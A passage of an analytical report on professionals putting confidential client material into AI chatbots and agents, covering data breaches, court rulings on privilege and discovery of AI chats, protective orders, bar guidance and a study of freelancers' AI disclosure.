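The best-known leak, one of the earliest, occurred at Samsung. In spring 2023, Korean media reported that its engineers had pasted source code and the contents of a meeting into ChatGPT, and the company soon restricted such tools. The secrets were Samsung's own, and no competitor is known to have obtained them. In May 2023, a health service that runs several hospitals in Perth, Australia, told staff to stop using ChatGPT for medical notes. The service later said that one doctor had used ChatGPT for a discharge summary and that no patient's confidentiality had been breached. OpenAI did not yet sell a business version of ChatGPT, so these cases provide little evidence about the choices professionals have now.

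Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a state programme that buys, rebuilds or raises homes in an area that flooded in 2022. According to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file held information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. The agency announced the breach on a public holiday in October, more than six months after the upload, as Dissent (2025) reported on DataBreaches.Net.

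The agency has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it. This doesn't count OpenAI, which received the file, so the data was exposed. The agency considers the risk of misuse low, and the only harm it acknowledges is distress. It now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools and limits manual downloads from its grants system. The download limits may matter more, because staff who can't export a spreadsheet can't upload it from a personal phone either.

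In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), judges of Britain's Upper Tribunal questioned Tahir Mohammed, a solicitor and immigration adviser, about a non-existent case he had cited. He told them he had also put e-mails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to get summaries. His firm had earlier described such summaries as an administrative task. He said he now realised that using ChatGPT this way was a data breach, and that he would inform the clients and his regulators. Nothing in the judges' account suggests that a client suffered as a result.

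### Chats that users had deleted

The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT conversations showed that a professional can lose control of a chat even after deleting it. The court issued it in May so that The New York Times could look for evidence of copyright infringement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI objected that the order was an overreach and put users' privacy at risk, but federal judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) reported. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September, as did its duty to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Lightcap.

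The dispute then moved from whether OpenAI had to keep chats to which ones it had to hand over. The Times originally wanted 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the requested chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave only about 2,000 relevant chats out of the 20 million. It proposed to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

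Wang relied on two safeguards. OpenAI had to de-identify the chats, and a protective order already limited who could see case material and what they could do with it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk with both in place. The redaction tests suggest that the protective order is the more important safeguard. A chat about a vet's divorce can remain recognisable after software removes every name, but the order allows few people to read it.

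The lawsuit is ongoing. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The company has now faced complaints both for keeping users' chats and for allegedly deleting them. In October, OpenAI told the court that its own expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026).

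If a client's contract was among the preserved chats, neither the consultant nor the client had chosen that exposure. The orders did not decide whether any particular chat was privileged, and no client is known to have been harmed. Courts may treat a request for one person's account differently. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the court in *Assini v. Hayward* quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT material of a defendant who had no lawyer.

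### Defence notes made with Claude

Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target, but before his arrest in November 2025, he used Claude to write reports about his possible defence. He entered some information he had learned from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge decided whether they were protected.

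In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that Heppner's documents were not protected. The government already had them, so he did not have to order Heppner to hand anything over. He considered two protections, and the difference between them explains most of the disagreement among courts since then.

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three:

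- **Lawyer:** Claude is not a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim.
- **Confidentiality:** Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties.
- **Legal advice:** Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sharing the results with them later could not make them privileged. Rakoff called this a closer question.

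The second point matters most to other professionals because they use the same services under similar terms. Part of it looks overstated. Rakoff cited the February 2025 policy, and according to Open Terms Archive's account of the change that autumn, users had to opt in to training until then. But the policy also let Anthropic disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena, and that part of the argument doesn't depend on training.

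The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff applied a narrow version that covers only what lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he created them.

### The courts that disagreed

Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, a federal court in Michigan protected a plaintiff's chats in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Warner, who represented herself, said she used ChatGPT only as a drafting tool. The court denied the defendants' demand for everything about her use of AI, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

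The Texas case, *Tate Group v. Legacy*, is closer to Heppner's because Kris Tate had lawyers but consulted ChatGPT on his own. Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and ruled on 3 June that most of them were work product. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* | *Tate Group* |
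|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Federal, criminal | Federal, civil | Texas, civil |
| Who used the AI | A defendant with lawyers | A plaintiff without a lawyer | A party with lawyers |
| AI system | Claude | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Whose preparation the court protected | The lawyer's | The party's own | The party's own |
| Result | No protection | Protected | Mostly protected |

One difference is whose thinking the rule protects. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes the result entirely to this wording, which may go too far, because the federal rule for civil cases also covers what a party prepares, and Warner won under it. Heppner's case was criminal, and Rakoff relied on appeal rulings that stress lawyers' mental processes. He also openly disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district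 that protected a party's own material.

Attorney-client privilege is also easier to lose than work-product protection. A client can lose the privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider, while work product usually loses its protection only if someone discloses it to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary much more likely to get it. An AI provider is a third party but not normally an opponent in the lawsuit, so Tate's chats could be protected as work product even if they would have failed Rakoff's test for attorney-client privilege.

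Foley & Lardner also describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with an AI system waives work product protection, but Rakoff did not hold that. He denied work product protection because of who had prepared the documents and why, and discussed waiver in a footnote about attorney-client privilege. The courts disagree less about AI than the commentary suggests. Their disagreement is more about the older question of whether a client who prepares a case alone deserves the same protection as a lawyer.

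Tate's protection did not cover some pages because they were not work product, and Dorfman ordered Tate's side to produce them. He also required it to disclose any of the other side's material that had been entered into ChatGPT. A litigant can therefore keep a ChatGPT conversation secret and still have to reveal a possible breach of a protective order.

Heppner lost all the protection he had claimed, while Tate's side lost it only for certain pages. This was a setback for Heppner because prosecutors could now read his notes, but the opinion can't show whether the notes changed the outcome of his case. Heppner himself, rather than a professional, had uploaded the confidential information.

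### When the lawyer uses the tool

A lawyer who uses AI to prepare for trial has a much stronger claim to work-product protection than Heppner did. The lawyer's own notes meet even Judge Rakoff's narrow test. Under the Texas approach, sending those notes to an AI provider would not normally end the protection, though the lawyer might still have to disclose which of the other side's documents were entered into the system.

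Attorney-client privilege is less certain. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. American courts have sometimes extended privilege to such helpers, for instance an accountant who explains a client's finances to the lawyer. But Rakoff's remark was tentative and concerned a client following his lawyers' instructions. It would not necessarily help a lawyer who pastes a client's e-mail into a consumer account, because an opponent could still quote the provider's terms, as Rakoff did, to argue that the e-mail was not kept confidential.

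Business accounts are the obvious way around this problem, but Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* points out that *Heppner* did not involve one. Bloomberg Law's commentary *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* says such services offer much stronger confidentiality. That seems right as a description of the contracts, but it is a prediction about how judges will treat them.

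An expert witness's prompts are harder to keep private than a lawyer's, because experts testify about how they reached their conclusions. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge held that prompts were part of the basis for an expert witness's opinions, because her team had used them to choose which documents she reviewed. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

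The consultant with the furniture maker's contract is in a different position from all of these people, because attorney-client privilege doesn't cover ordinary business advice. A court could demand the contract whether or not the consultant had used AI, but after the upload another company also holds a copy.

### The British view

The Upper Tribunal was stricter than any of the American courts. Commenting on Mohammed's uploads, the judges wrote that putting client letters into an "open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". In their view, this breaches confidentiality and waives privilege, and a lawyer who does it should report it to their own regulator and consult the data protection regulator. According to Osborne Clarke, this was the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on how putting privileged material into an AI tool affects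 privilege.

The comment has less legal force than its wording suggests, because the hearing was about fake citations and nobody had asked the judges to decide whether an opponent could see a particular document. Mohammed's clients did not lose privilege in any dispute. According to EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse* (2026), the tribunal's one referral to the solicitors' regulator concerned a supervisor in the other case, which was about false citations.

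The judges also described the technology inaccurately. They called the tools open source, but Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that they are proprietary services. A letter in a ChatGPT account is stored on OpenAI's servers. Staff may read it and a court may order OpenAI to produce it, but strangers can't find it with a search engine. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the decision.

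The judges named Microsoft Copilot as a safe alternative. However, the law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that many providers offer public and business versions of the same tool under very different terms, so a product's name is a poor guide to its safety. A solicitor who reads the decision as approval of every version of Copilot could make the mistake the judges warned about.

The Chancellor of the High Court, one of England's most senior judges, made a more careful statement in his April 2026 speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He accepted that there may be more to say about what happens to text in public systems, but said nobody can assume it stays confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always consulted textbooks and other sources.

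The Chancellor was less definite about people who ask ChatGPT instead of a lawyer for legal advice. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend this privilege to advice from tax accountants, and anyone who wanted to extend it to AI would have to overcome the same objections. This resembles Rakoff's first point, although the Chancellor took no position on whether the law should change.

### Conditions set by a court

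Lawyers often receive confidential documents from the other side during a lawsuit. The protective order, more than privilege, determines what they may do with those documents, and courts have started to address AI in these orders.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.*, people who live near a chemical plant in Kansas City are suing its current and former owners over emissions. An existing order in effect limited AI use for confidential documents to "closed" tools that kept the data secure, did not train general models on it and could delete it. On 25 March 2026, Judge Angel Mitchell of the US District Court for the District of Kansas extended these limits to everything the parties exchange, including documents not marked confidential.

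A party may post a non-confidential document on a website or give it to a newspaper, but may not put it into a public chatbot. The residents pointed out this apparent inconsistency, and also argued that the change would increase their costs, restrict their free speech and was based on speculation. Mitchell replied that they had not quantified the costs and could still publish the documents. She also thought that public AI tools could gather information on a new scale, with no practical way to get it back.

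That last argument depends on the claim that public tools continually learn from whatever users enter. The companies supplied no affidavit from a security expert, and Mitchell gave weight to the residents' failure to answer the point directly. That claim is too broad for current services, since ChatGPT users can switch training off. Her argument about incentives is stronger. Companies often have to hand over huge files of mostly irrelevant material, and they might hand over less or black out more if opponents could upload all of it. She limited her findings to the risks in this case, which involves critical infrastructure and European privacy law.

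"Open" in this order means a publicly available service, not an open model that people can download. Under *Jeffries*, a lawyer's use of Gemma 4 on an office computer would probably count as closed, even though Gemma 4 is an open model.

In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court required the AI provider's contract to guarantee deletion of confidential information on request. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the court recognised this rules out most free or cheap tools and could disadvantage people who represent themselves, but thought the risks too real to ignore. Since October 2025, an order had barred even Warner, who kept her own chats private, from uploading confidential documents to any AI platform, as Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report.

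Such an order can apply to someone who never pastes anything into an AI tool, as a ruling of 2 December 2026 shows. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against Airbnb in a trade mark case, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his computer. He let Codex, an AI agent tied to his ChatGPT account, open the folder when it worked on the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded" but conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. Judge Jennifer Wieland decided that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them to it, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

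Tillman's mistake was not first certifying in writing that the files would be secure and that he could delete them from the AI tool. A better account would not have fixed this, since he said he already had at least a ChatGPT Business account. He later said he couldn't vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems, which is true of almost any customer. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Either side could still object to the district judge.

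The access itself was the violation, whether or not anyone misused the files. Many interviewees described deciding what to paste, but that habit offers little protection once an agent can open a whole folder. A consultant who lets an agent tidy up a documents folder may expose the data of every client whose files are in it.

### A discovery that looked familiar

Some professionals fear that a provider will learn from their prompts and use the ideas itself. A dispute in autumn 2026 raised a similar concern without confirming it. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

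Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

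The Copenhagen team chose to share its work with Claude, so the text reached Anthropic. The dispute is over whether it went any further. Two groups that search similar databases can find the same thing independently, so a close match between their results doesn't prove copying. Training records, access logs and the instructions given to the agents would be much better evidence, and Anthropic holds most of it. Its consumer terms allow training on chats if the user permits it, so the terms alone don't support the denial, which is a factual claim about Claude's training.

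The possible harm also differs from that in a privilege dispute. Scientists mainly risk losing credit for being first, and they can lose it to an honest competitor. To show that sharing the work with Claude caused the loss, the team would need evidence that the shared work influenced the search. Mestre does not claim in the complaint that it did.

### Why the cases give no rate

Published cases can show that professionals upload confidential data to AI tools, but not how often. Estimating the number of uploads would require dividing the known cases by the share of uploads that become known, and nobody knows that share. Ten known cases would mean 1,000 uploads if one in 100 becomes known, and a million if one in 100,000 does. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of times professionals used AI on client data, which is unknown too.

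The cases came to light in unusual ways. Mohammed's uploads were discovered because he had cited a case that didn't exist, Tillman's use of AI came out under questioning by his opponent's lawyers, and the FBI found Heppner's documents in a search. A solicitor who uploads the same kind of letter and gets an accurate summary may never have to explain the upload. Public bodies such as the agency in New South Wales have to report breaches, but a designer who breaks a non-disclosure agreement may be the only person who knows.

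The sample of court rulings is also skewed toward people who prepared their own cases with AI, such as Warner and Tillman, and whose opponents thought the chats were worth fighting over. Lawyers with business accounts rarely appear in these rulings, perhaps because they are more careful, or perhaps only because nobody has asked for their prompts. The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, since one order in the New York Times lawsuit covered millions of chats.

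The lack of proven harm is weak evidence of safety. A client who gets a worse deal because the other side knew its lowest price would usually blame the negotiation. Even a client who suspected a leak would struggle to trace it to a prompt, especially one a consultant sent months earlier and never mentioned.

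## Professional rules, workplace policies and telling clients

On 31 October 2026, the New York State Bar Association, a voluntary body for the state's lawyers, approved 20 guidelines on AI. The guidelines don't amend New York's binding conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out, but they show firms how bar leaders expect the existing duties to apply. Lawyers now have more written advice on AI than most other professionals do. Freelancers often have only their clients' instructions, and a client may not give any.

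### What bar associations ask of lawyers

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has two guidelines on confidentiality and one on communication, disclosure and consent. Its guideline on supervising staff who aren't lawyers also covers vendors and automated systems. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT on a case is therefore responsible for the work, much like one who hires a paralegal or an outside transcription firm.

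AI recording of conversations and AI agents each have their own guideline. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the best-known national advice on lawyers' use of generative AI, does not cover either in a separate section. Agents have since become a practical problem, as Tillman found when his agent opened a folder of Airbnb's files.

The ABA says lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the case into a "self-learning" AI tool. Such a tool learns from what users enter, so its output could later reveal that information to someone else. According to The Bar Examiner, lawyers don't need consent if they enter nothing about the case, for example when they use the tool only to generate ideas. The law firm Mitchell Williams explains that whether lawyers must tell clients about other uses of AI depends on the facts of each case.

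This test leaves a gap because switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't stop OpenAI from storing a client's documents. A lawyer who switches it off could argue that the tool no longer learns from the documents, so the ABA's consent requirement doesn't apply.

The New York City Bar Association, which is separate from the state association, used a broader test in 2024. According to NY Daily Record (2024), the association required client consent for systems that share lawyers' input with third parties or use it for their own purposes, and gave ChatGPT as an example. It did not require consent for "closed systems" built on a firm's own protected databases, but lawyers still had to maintain confidentiality within the firm. It also advised lawyers to review a tool's terms regularly in case the vendor had started training on their material.

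The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) covers the use of AI to record, transcribe and summarise lawyers' conversations with people who aren't their clients, such as witnesses. Lawyers may do this if they have permission, but Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reports that the association warned that being allowed to doesn't mean they should. An opponent may later demand the recording, which would include careless remarks that a lawyer's own notes would leave out. *Be Cautious When Using AI for Client Meetings* (Melnitsky, 2025) reports that speakers at a State Bar webinar told lawyers to make sure the AI tools they use in client meetings are private and secure.

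The New York State Bar Association has also become stricter about fees. In 2024, its task force treated time saved by AI as one factor in whether a fee was reasonable, and asked lawyers to state any AI surcharge in the engagement letter (Legal Tech Monitor, 2024). The association now tells lawyers not to bill for time AI saved them or time they spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Lawyers who charge by the hour therefore have less to gain from hiding their AI use, and may need to explain to clients why a familiar task suddenly costs much less.

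Other states may not follow New York. California's regulators revised their AI proposals in June 2026 after public comments and raised the threshold for a confidentiality violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026).

Psychologists have a more general duty to seek consent. Under the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance, informed consent is an ethical obligation, and psychologists should explain an AI tool's purpose, benefits and risks to patients. This duty doesn't depend on whether the tool learns from what they enter, so a therapist who wants to record sessions would have to discuss the recording software with the patient even if the provider promised never to train on the recordings.

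The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, which ran until May 2026, required both sides to disclose AI use. Writers needed the studio's consent to use AI, and studios had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material. A similar clause would help the freelance designers whose clients send them AI-generated images, but most have no union contract.

### A solo lawyer and a divorce file

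Lawyers at small firms find tools such as ChatGPT and Claude increasingly useful and fairly cheap, but aren't sure whether they can upload client documents without breaching their duty of confidentiality. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, describes this as a common problem among the lawyers he has spoken to. A large firm can have specialists review a contract and may be able to negotiate changes, while a solo lawyer usually has to accept the standard terms. The professional rules don't list which terms are good enough.

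The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which regulates the state's lawyers, wrote *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025) mainly for solo and small-firm lawyers. In its method, lawyers classify the information, classify the tool, check and document the tool's safeguards, and then decide what to tell the client. None of this is mandatory, but the ARDC says that following such a method may help lawyers show that they acted reasonably.

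Suppose a solo lawyer in Illinois represents the vet from the redaction example in her divorce. The lawyer wants AI to help with four tasks:

- writing a checklist of documents that any divorce client should bring
- explaining how courts divide pensions, without naming the client
- improving a letter to the husband's lawyer
- summarising the client's bank statements and medical records

The checklist is general information because it doesn't concern a particular case. The letter is confidential information. The bank statements and medical records are sensitive personal information, the highest of the four levels.

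The pension question is harder to classify. The ARDC counts information as de-identified only if there is no reasonable likelihood that someone could use it to work out who the client is or what the case is about. Removing the client's name isn't enough, as the redaction example showed. If the lawyer also leaves out the town and the client's occupation, and gives only the ages and the length of the marriage, the question probably counts as de-identified.

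The lawyer must then classify the account. The ARDC calls the free version of ChatGPT a "public" tool and ChatGPT Plus and Pro "consumer" tools. OpenAI's terms on retention and training are much the same for all three, so the distinction can't be based on those terms. A lawyer who upgrades from Free to Plus shouldn't assume that the client is better protected.

The ARDC gives an example of how a lawyer might combine the two classifications:

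| Information | Free account | Paid consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Allowed without telling clients | Allowed without telling clients | Allowed without telling clients |
| De-identified | Informed consent advised | Notice and a chance to opt out | Notice and a chance to opt out |
| Confidential | Not allowed | Possible with safeguards on and informed consent | Notice and a chance to opt out |
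| Sensitive personal | Not allowed | Not allowed | Informed written consent |

The guide also has a higher "enterprise" category for tools with the fullest safeguards. In its example, a lawyer can use these tools for de-identified information without restriction, and for confidential information if the client gets notice and a chance to opt out. The written consent in the last row of the table applies to business tools that lack some of those safeguards.

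In this example, a business account is the most practical choice for the lawyer. The lawyer could use it for all four tasks, though the bank statements and medical records require the client's written consent. With ChatGPT Plus, the lawyer could write the checklist, ask the pension question after telling the client, and perhaps improve the letter with training switched off and the client's informed consent. The lawyer would have to summarise the bank statements and medical records without ChatGPT Plus.

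The ARDC's example is more permissive than the ABA's opinion in one respect, because it requires only notice to the client for a paid consumer account. The ABA would want informed consent before the lawyer put even de-identified facts about the client's pension into a self-learning tool, since those facts still relate to the representation. Asking for consent would satisfy both and add little work, because the lawyer has to contact the client anyway.

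Before buying the account, the lawyer needs to read its current terms, especially on whether the provider trains on the content, how long it keeps deleted chats, when its staff may read them, and whether it will warn the customer about a legal demand. If the provider is OpenAI, the lawyer should also check whether the client's medical records require a healthcare addendum.

The rules on technology don't require every lawyer to buy the strongest protection available. According to the ARDC, Illinois judges safeguards by five factors: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without more protection, what the protection costs, how hard it is to set up, and how much it hinders the lawyer's work. A solo lawyer can therefore take cost into account. But a small budget would be a poor excuse for putting medical records into a free account, because the lawyer could choose not to upload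 them.

A local model would avoid sharing the documents with a provider, but the ARDC warns that these systems carry "the heaviest operational burden" and says firms should treat them like their other important servers. For someone without IT support, a badly maintained local model could be less safe than a well-chosen business account.

The client then needs enough information to make an informed decision. The lawyer should tell her which provider will receive which documents, how long the provider may keep them, and that a court could demand them. The lawyer should also explain what happens if she refuses, for example that the lawyer will summarise the bank statements by hand and charge for the extra hours. The ABA doesn't accept a general sentence about AI in an engagement letter as informed consent. This is also a good time to warn her against discussing the case with a chatbot herself,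 since a column in the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professionalism Forum* argues that the loss of privilege in *Heppner* could extend to civil cases.

Consent doesn't make an unsuitable tool acceptable. The ARDC treats notice and consent as extra safeguards that don't shift the risk from lawyer to client. This seems right, because a client going through a divorce, for example, can't easily judge a provider's terms and may agree to whatever the lawyer suggests. For most information, the ARDC still prefers giving clients notice and a chance to opt out. It cites an Illinois health authority that chose a similar approach for sharing patients' records because it thought this would give patients more choice without the paperwork of asking each one for formal consent.

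Clients may not always be able to opt out of AI. If Microsoft builds AI into the core of Microsoft 365, all of a firm's documents could pass through it, including sensitive ones. The ARDC accepts that a lawyer might be unable to exclude one client's files and might reasonably invest in stronger safeguards instead. The lawyer should still tell the client this, because she could otherwise believe that refusing AI keeps it away from her documents.

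Finally, the lawyer needs a record of the decision. A page in the client's file could list the date, the type of account, the training setting, the kind of information and what the client agreed to, and include a saved copy of the terms. It doesn't need to repeat the confidential text, but if an expert witness relies on the output, the lawyer should keep the prompts because a court may require them later. The guide includes a checklist for reviewing terms, a sample client notice, an office policy and a consent form, according to 2Civility, an Illinois site on lawyers' professionalism.

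### What freelancers tell their clients

Freelance writers, designers and data analysts usually have no regulator to tell them when to tell clients they used AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how freelancers decide and what their clients expect. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. They also asked the clients for their AI policies and showed a selection to another 100 freelancers, who explained what they thought the policies allowed.

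About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. The interviews revealed five approaches to AI-use disclosure, which means telling a client or employer about the use of AI in the work:

| Approach | Freelancers (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Tell the client only if asked | 16 |
| Tell the client, but stress that AI was only a helper | 9 |
| Decide case by case | 8 |
| Tell the client openly, for example in the proposal | 5 |
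| Never tell the client | 3 |

Most of those who waited to be asked considered AI so ordinary that mentioning it felt unnecessary or awkward, like discussing which program they used for e-mail. They weren't afraid of the client's reaction. Nearly two thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work itself. One interviewee treated a client's failure to object as "a silent 'yes'".

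Clients were much less sure they could recognise AI use. They rated their confidence at 3.11 out of 5 on average, just above the midpoint, and the freelance platforms gave them no tools for detecting AI. A client who says nothing about AI use may therefore simply not have noticed it.

The paper's summary states that clients prefer freelancers to tell them about AI use proactively, but the survey figures support a weaker conclusion. Clients were more likely than freelancers to expect proactive disclosure, but most clients did not expect it. Only 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use proactively, and 8.6% of freelancers expected to do so. Disclosure seemed unnecessary to 40.7% of clients and 53.8% of freelancers.

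The client figures also seem to come from about 54 people, fewer than the total of 145 suggests. A group of that size fits the percentages (25.9% would be 14 clients) and the reported size of the difference. The difference between clients and freelancers is statistically significant, but the exact share of clients who want to hear about AI is uncertain.

Freelancers also guessed whether a client allowed AI at all. Some treated low pay and a short deadline as permission. One thought that a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday was "a clear green light for AI". Among clients, 78% said they would permit some use of AI, while 66% of freelancers believed they were allowed to use it. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that some freelancers keep quiet about AI use that the client would have accepted.

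The study's title comes from a freelancer who thought it better to ask for forgiveness than permission, because the benefits of AI outweighed the risk that a client would object. This approach can work when the only issue is how the freelancer did the job, since a client who dislikes the result can ask for changes or a refund. It works badly for confidentiality, because by the time the client asks, the AI provider already has the client's documents. Even if the freelancer then answers honestly, they have still shared the data without permission.

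### How freelancers misread clients' policies

Most misunderstandings arose when clients allowed AI for only part of the work. Their policies distinguished between "minor" and "major" tasks, but freelancers and clients disagreed about which tasks were which. Freelancers considered drafting an e-mail minor, while clients considered it major if the e-mail went to a customer or employer. They agreed that correcting spelling was minor.

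Clients consistently called idea generation a major task, while many freelancers saw early brainstorming as minor. A designer who uses AI just for early ideas may therefore break a policy that limits AI to minor tasks.

Each of the 100 freelancers read one policy from each of five categories, ranging from no AI to full automation. They interpreted restrictive policies as allowing more AI use than the clients intended, especially policies that limited AI to minor tasks, and the most permissive policies as allowing less.

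Random mistakes could explain part of this pattern. People can only misread a total ban as allowing too much and permission for full automation as allowing too little, so their errors would pull the averages toward the middle. But the two sides also disagreed about specific tasks, most strongly under the policies that allowed AI for minor or major tasks, so the confusion about partial use seems real.

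When clients allowed AI for minor or major tasks, most thought freelancers did not need to disclose using it, but about half of freelancers thought they would have to tell the client without being asked. When clients banned AI, they expected freelancers to admit any violation, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to stay silent. A ban can therefore make it harder for a client to find out that a freelancer has put confidential material into a chatbot.

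Hwang and colleagues found that many policies gave little guidance because they focused on what could go wrong. Clients told freelancers to use common sense, to avoid "sensitive topics" without saying which ones, or not to let AI make final decisions. A freelancer analysing a client's sales figures could upload the whole customer list and still obey the last rule by writing the conclusion personally. Even bans could be unclear, since some "no AI" policies still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work.

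Lists of prohibitions also leave out most of people's daily work. If a policy forbids AI for final decisions and sensitive topics, a translator still doesn't know whether they may use AI to draft a product description. Hwang and colleagues recommend giving examples of permitted and prohibited uses side by side, with an example of what to tell the client.

One of their suggested permissions would allow AI for "summarizing client-provided documents". Because it doesn't specify the type of account, a consultant could follow it and still paste a client's contract into a free chatbot. A better clause would name the type of account and exclude certain documents, such as those covered by another company's non-disclosure agreement.

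### Approved tools, tiers and bans

Employers use similar rules, but they can also supply an account and control what staff upload. The simplest policy is a list of approved tools, which works best when it names the exact account, not just the product. Tiered policies also vary by the type of information, as the Illinois table does, so an employee might be allowed to use a consumer account for a public press release but need a business account for a client's contract.

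Some clients in the freelance study forbade people to log in to AI tools with company accounts. This may keep staff from connecting AI to company systems, but if the policy doesn't ban AI itself, it can also lead people to use personal accounts, whose terms may give the client's documents less protection.

Training remains uncommon in the surveys, although it could help professionals interpret vague categories such as "sensitive". In the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, respondents who had a policy knew only slightly more about OpenAI's terms than those who didn't. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers who had previously worked under explicit AI policies were better at interpreting new ones. They may have learned from practice with real examples, but they may also be more experienced in general.

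Some evidence supports the common argument that bans drive staff to unapproved tools, but none of it shows that a ban increases the amount of client data people share. The temporary worker in New South Wales used ChatGPT even though the agency hadn't authorised it, and a safety manager at Argonne expected employees to prefer outside tools that were more capable than the laboratory's own. The freelancers' silence under bans suggests that managers would miss some of this use.

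The number of people who break a ban is a misleading measure of its effect, because the ban makes previously allowed use unapproved. Suppose 60 people at a firm use its business account for client documents. The firm then bans AI, and 45 of them stop while 15 switch to personal accounts. Unapproved use rises from zero to 15 people, but the number who share client documents with a provider falls from 60 to 15.

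The ban doesn't necessarily make clients safer, because a personal account may offer less protection. If using a personal account is more than four times as risky per person as using the business account, the ban increases the total risk. If all 60 people were already using personal accounts, the ban would reduce it. An employer therefore needs to know which accounts people used before the ban and how many still use AI after it.

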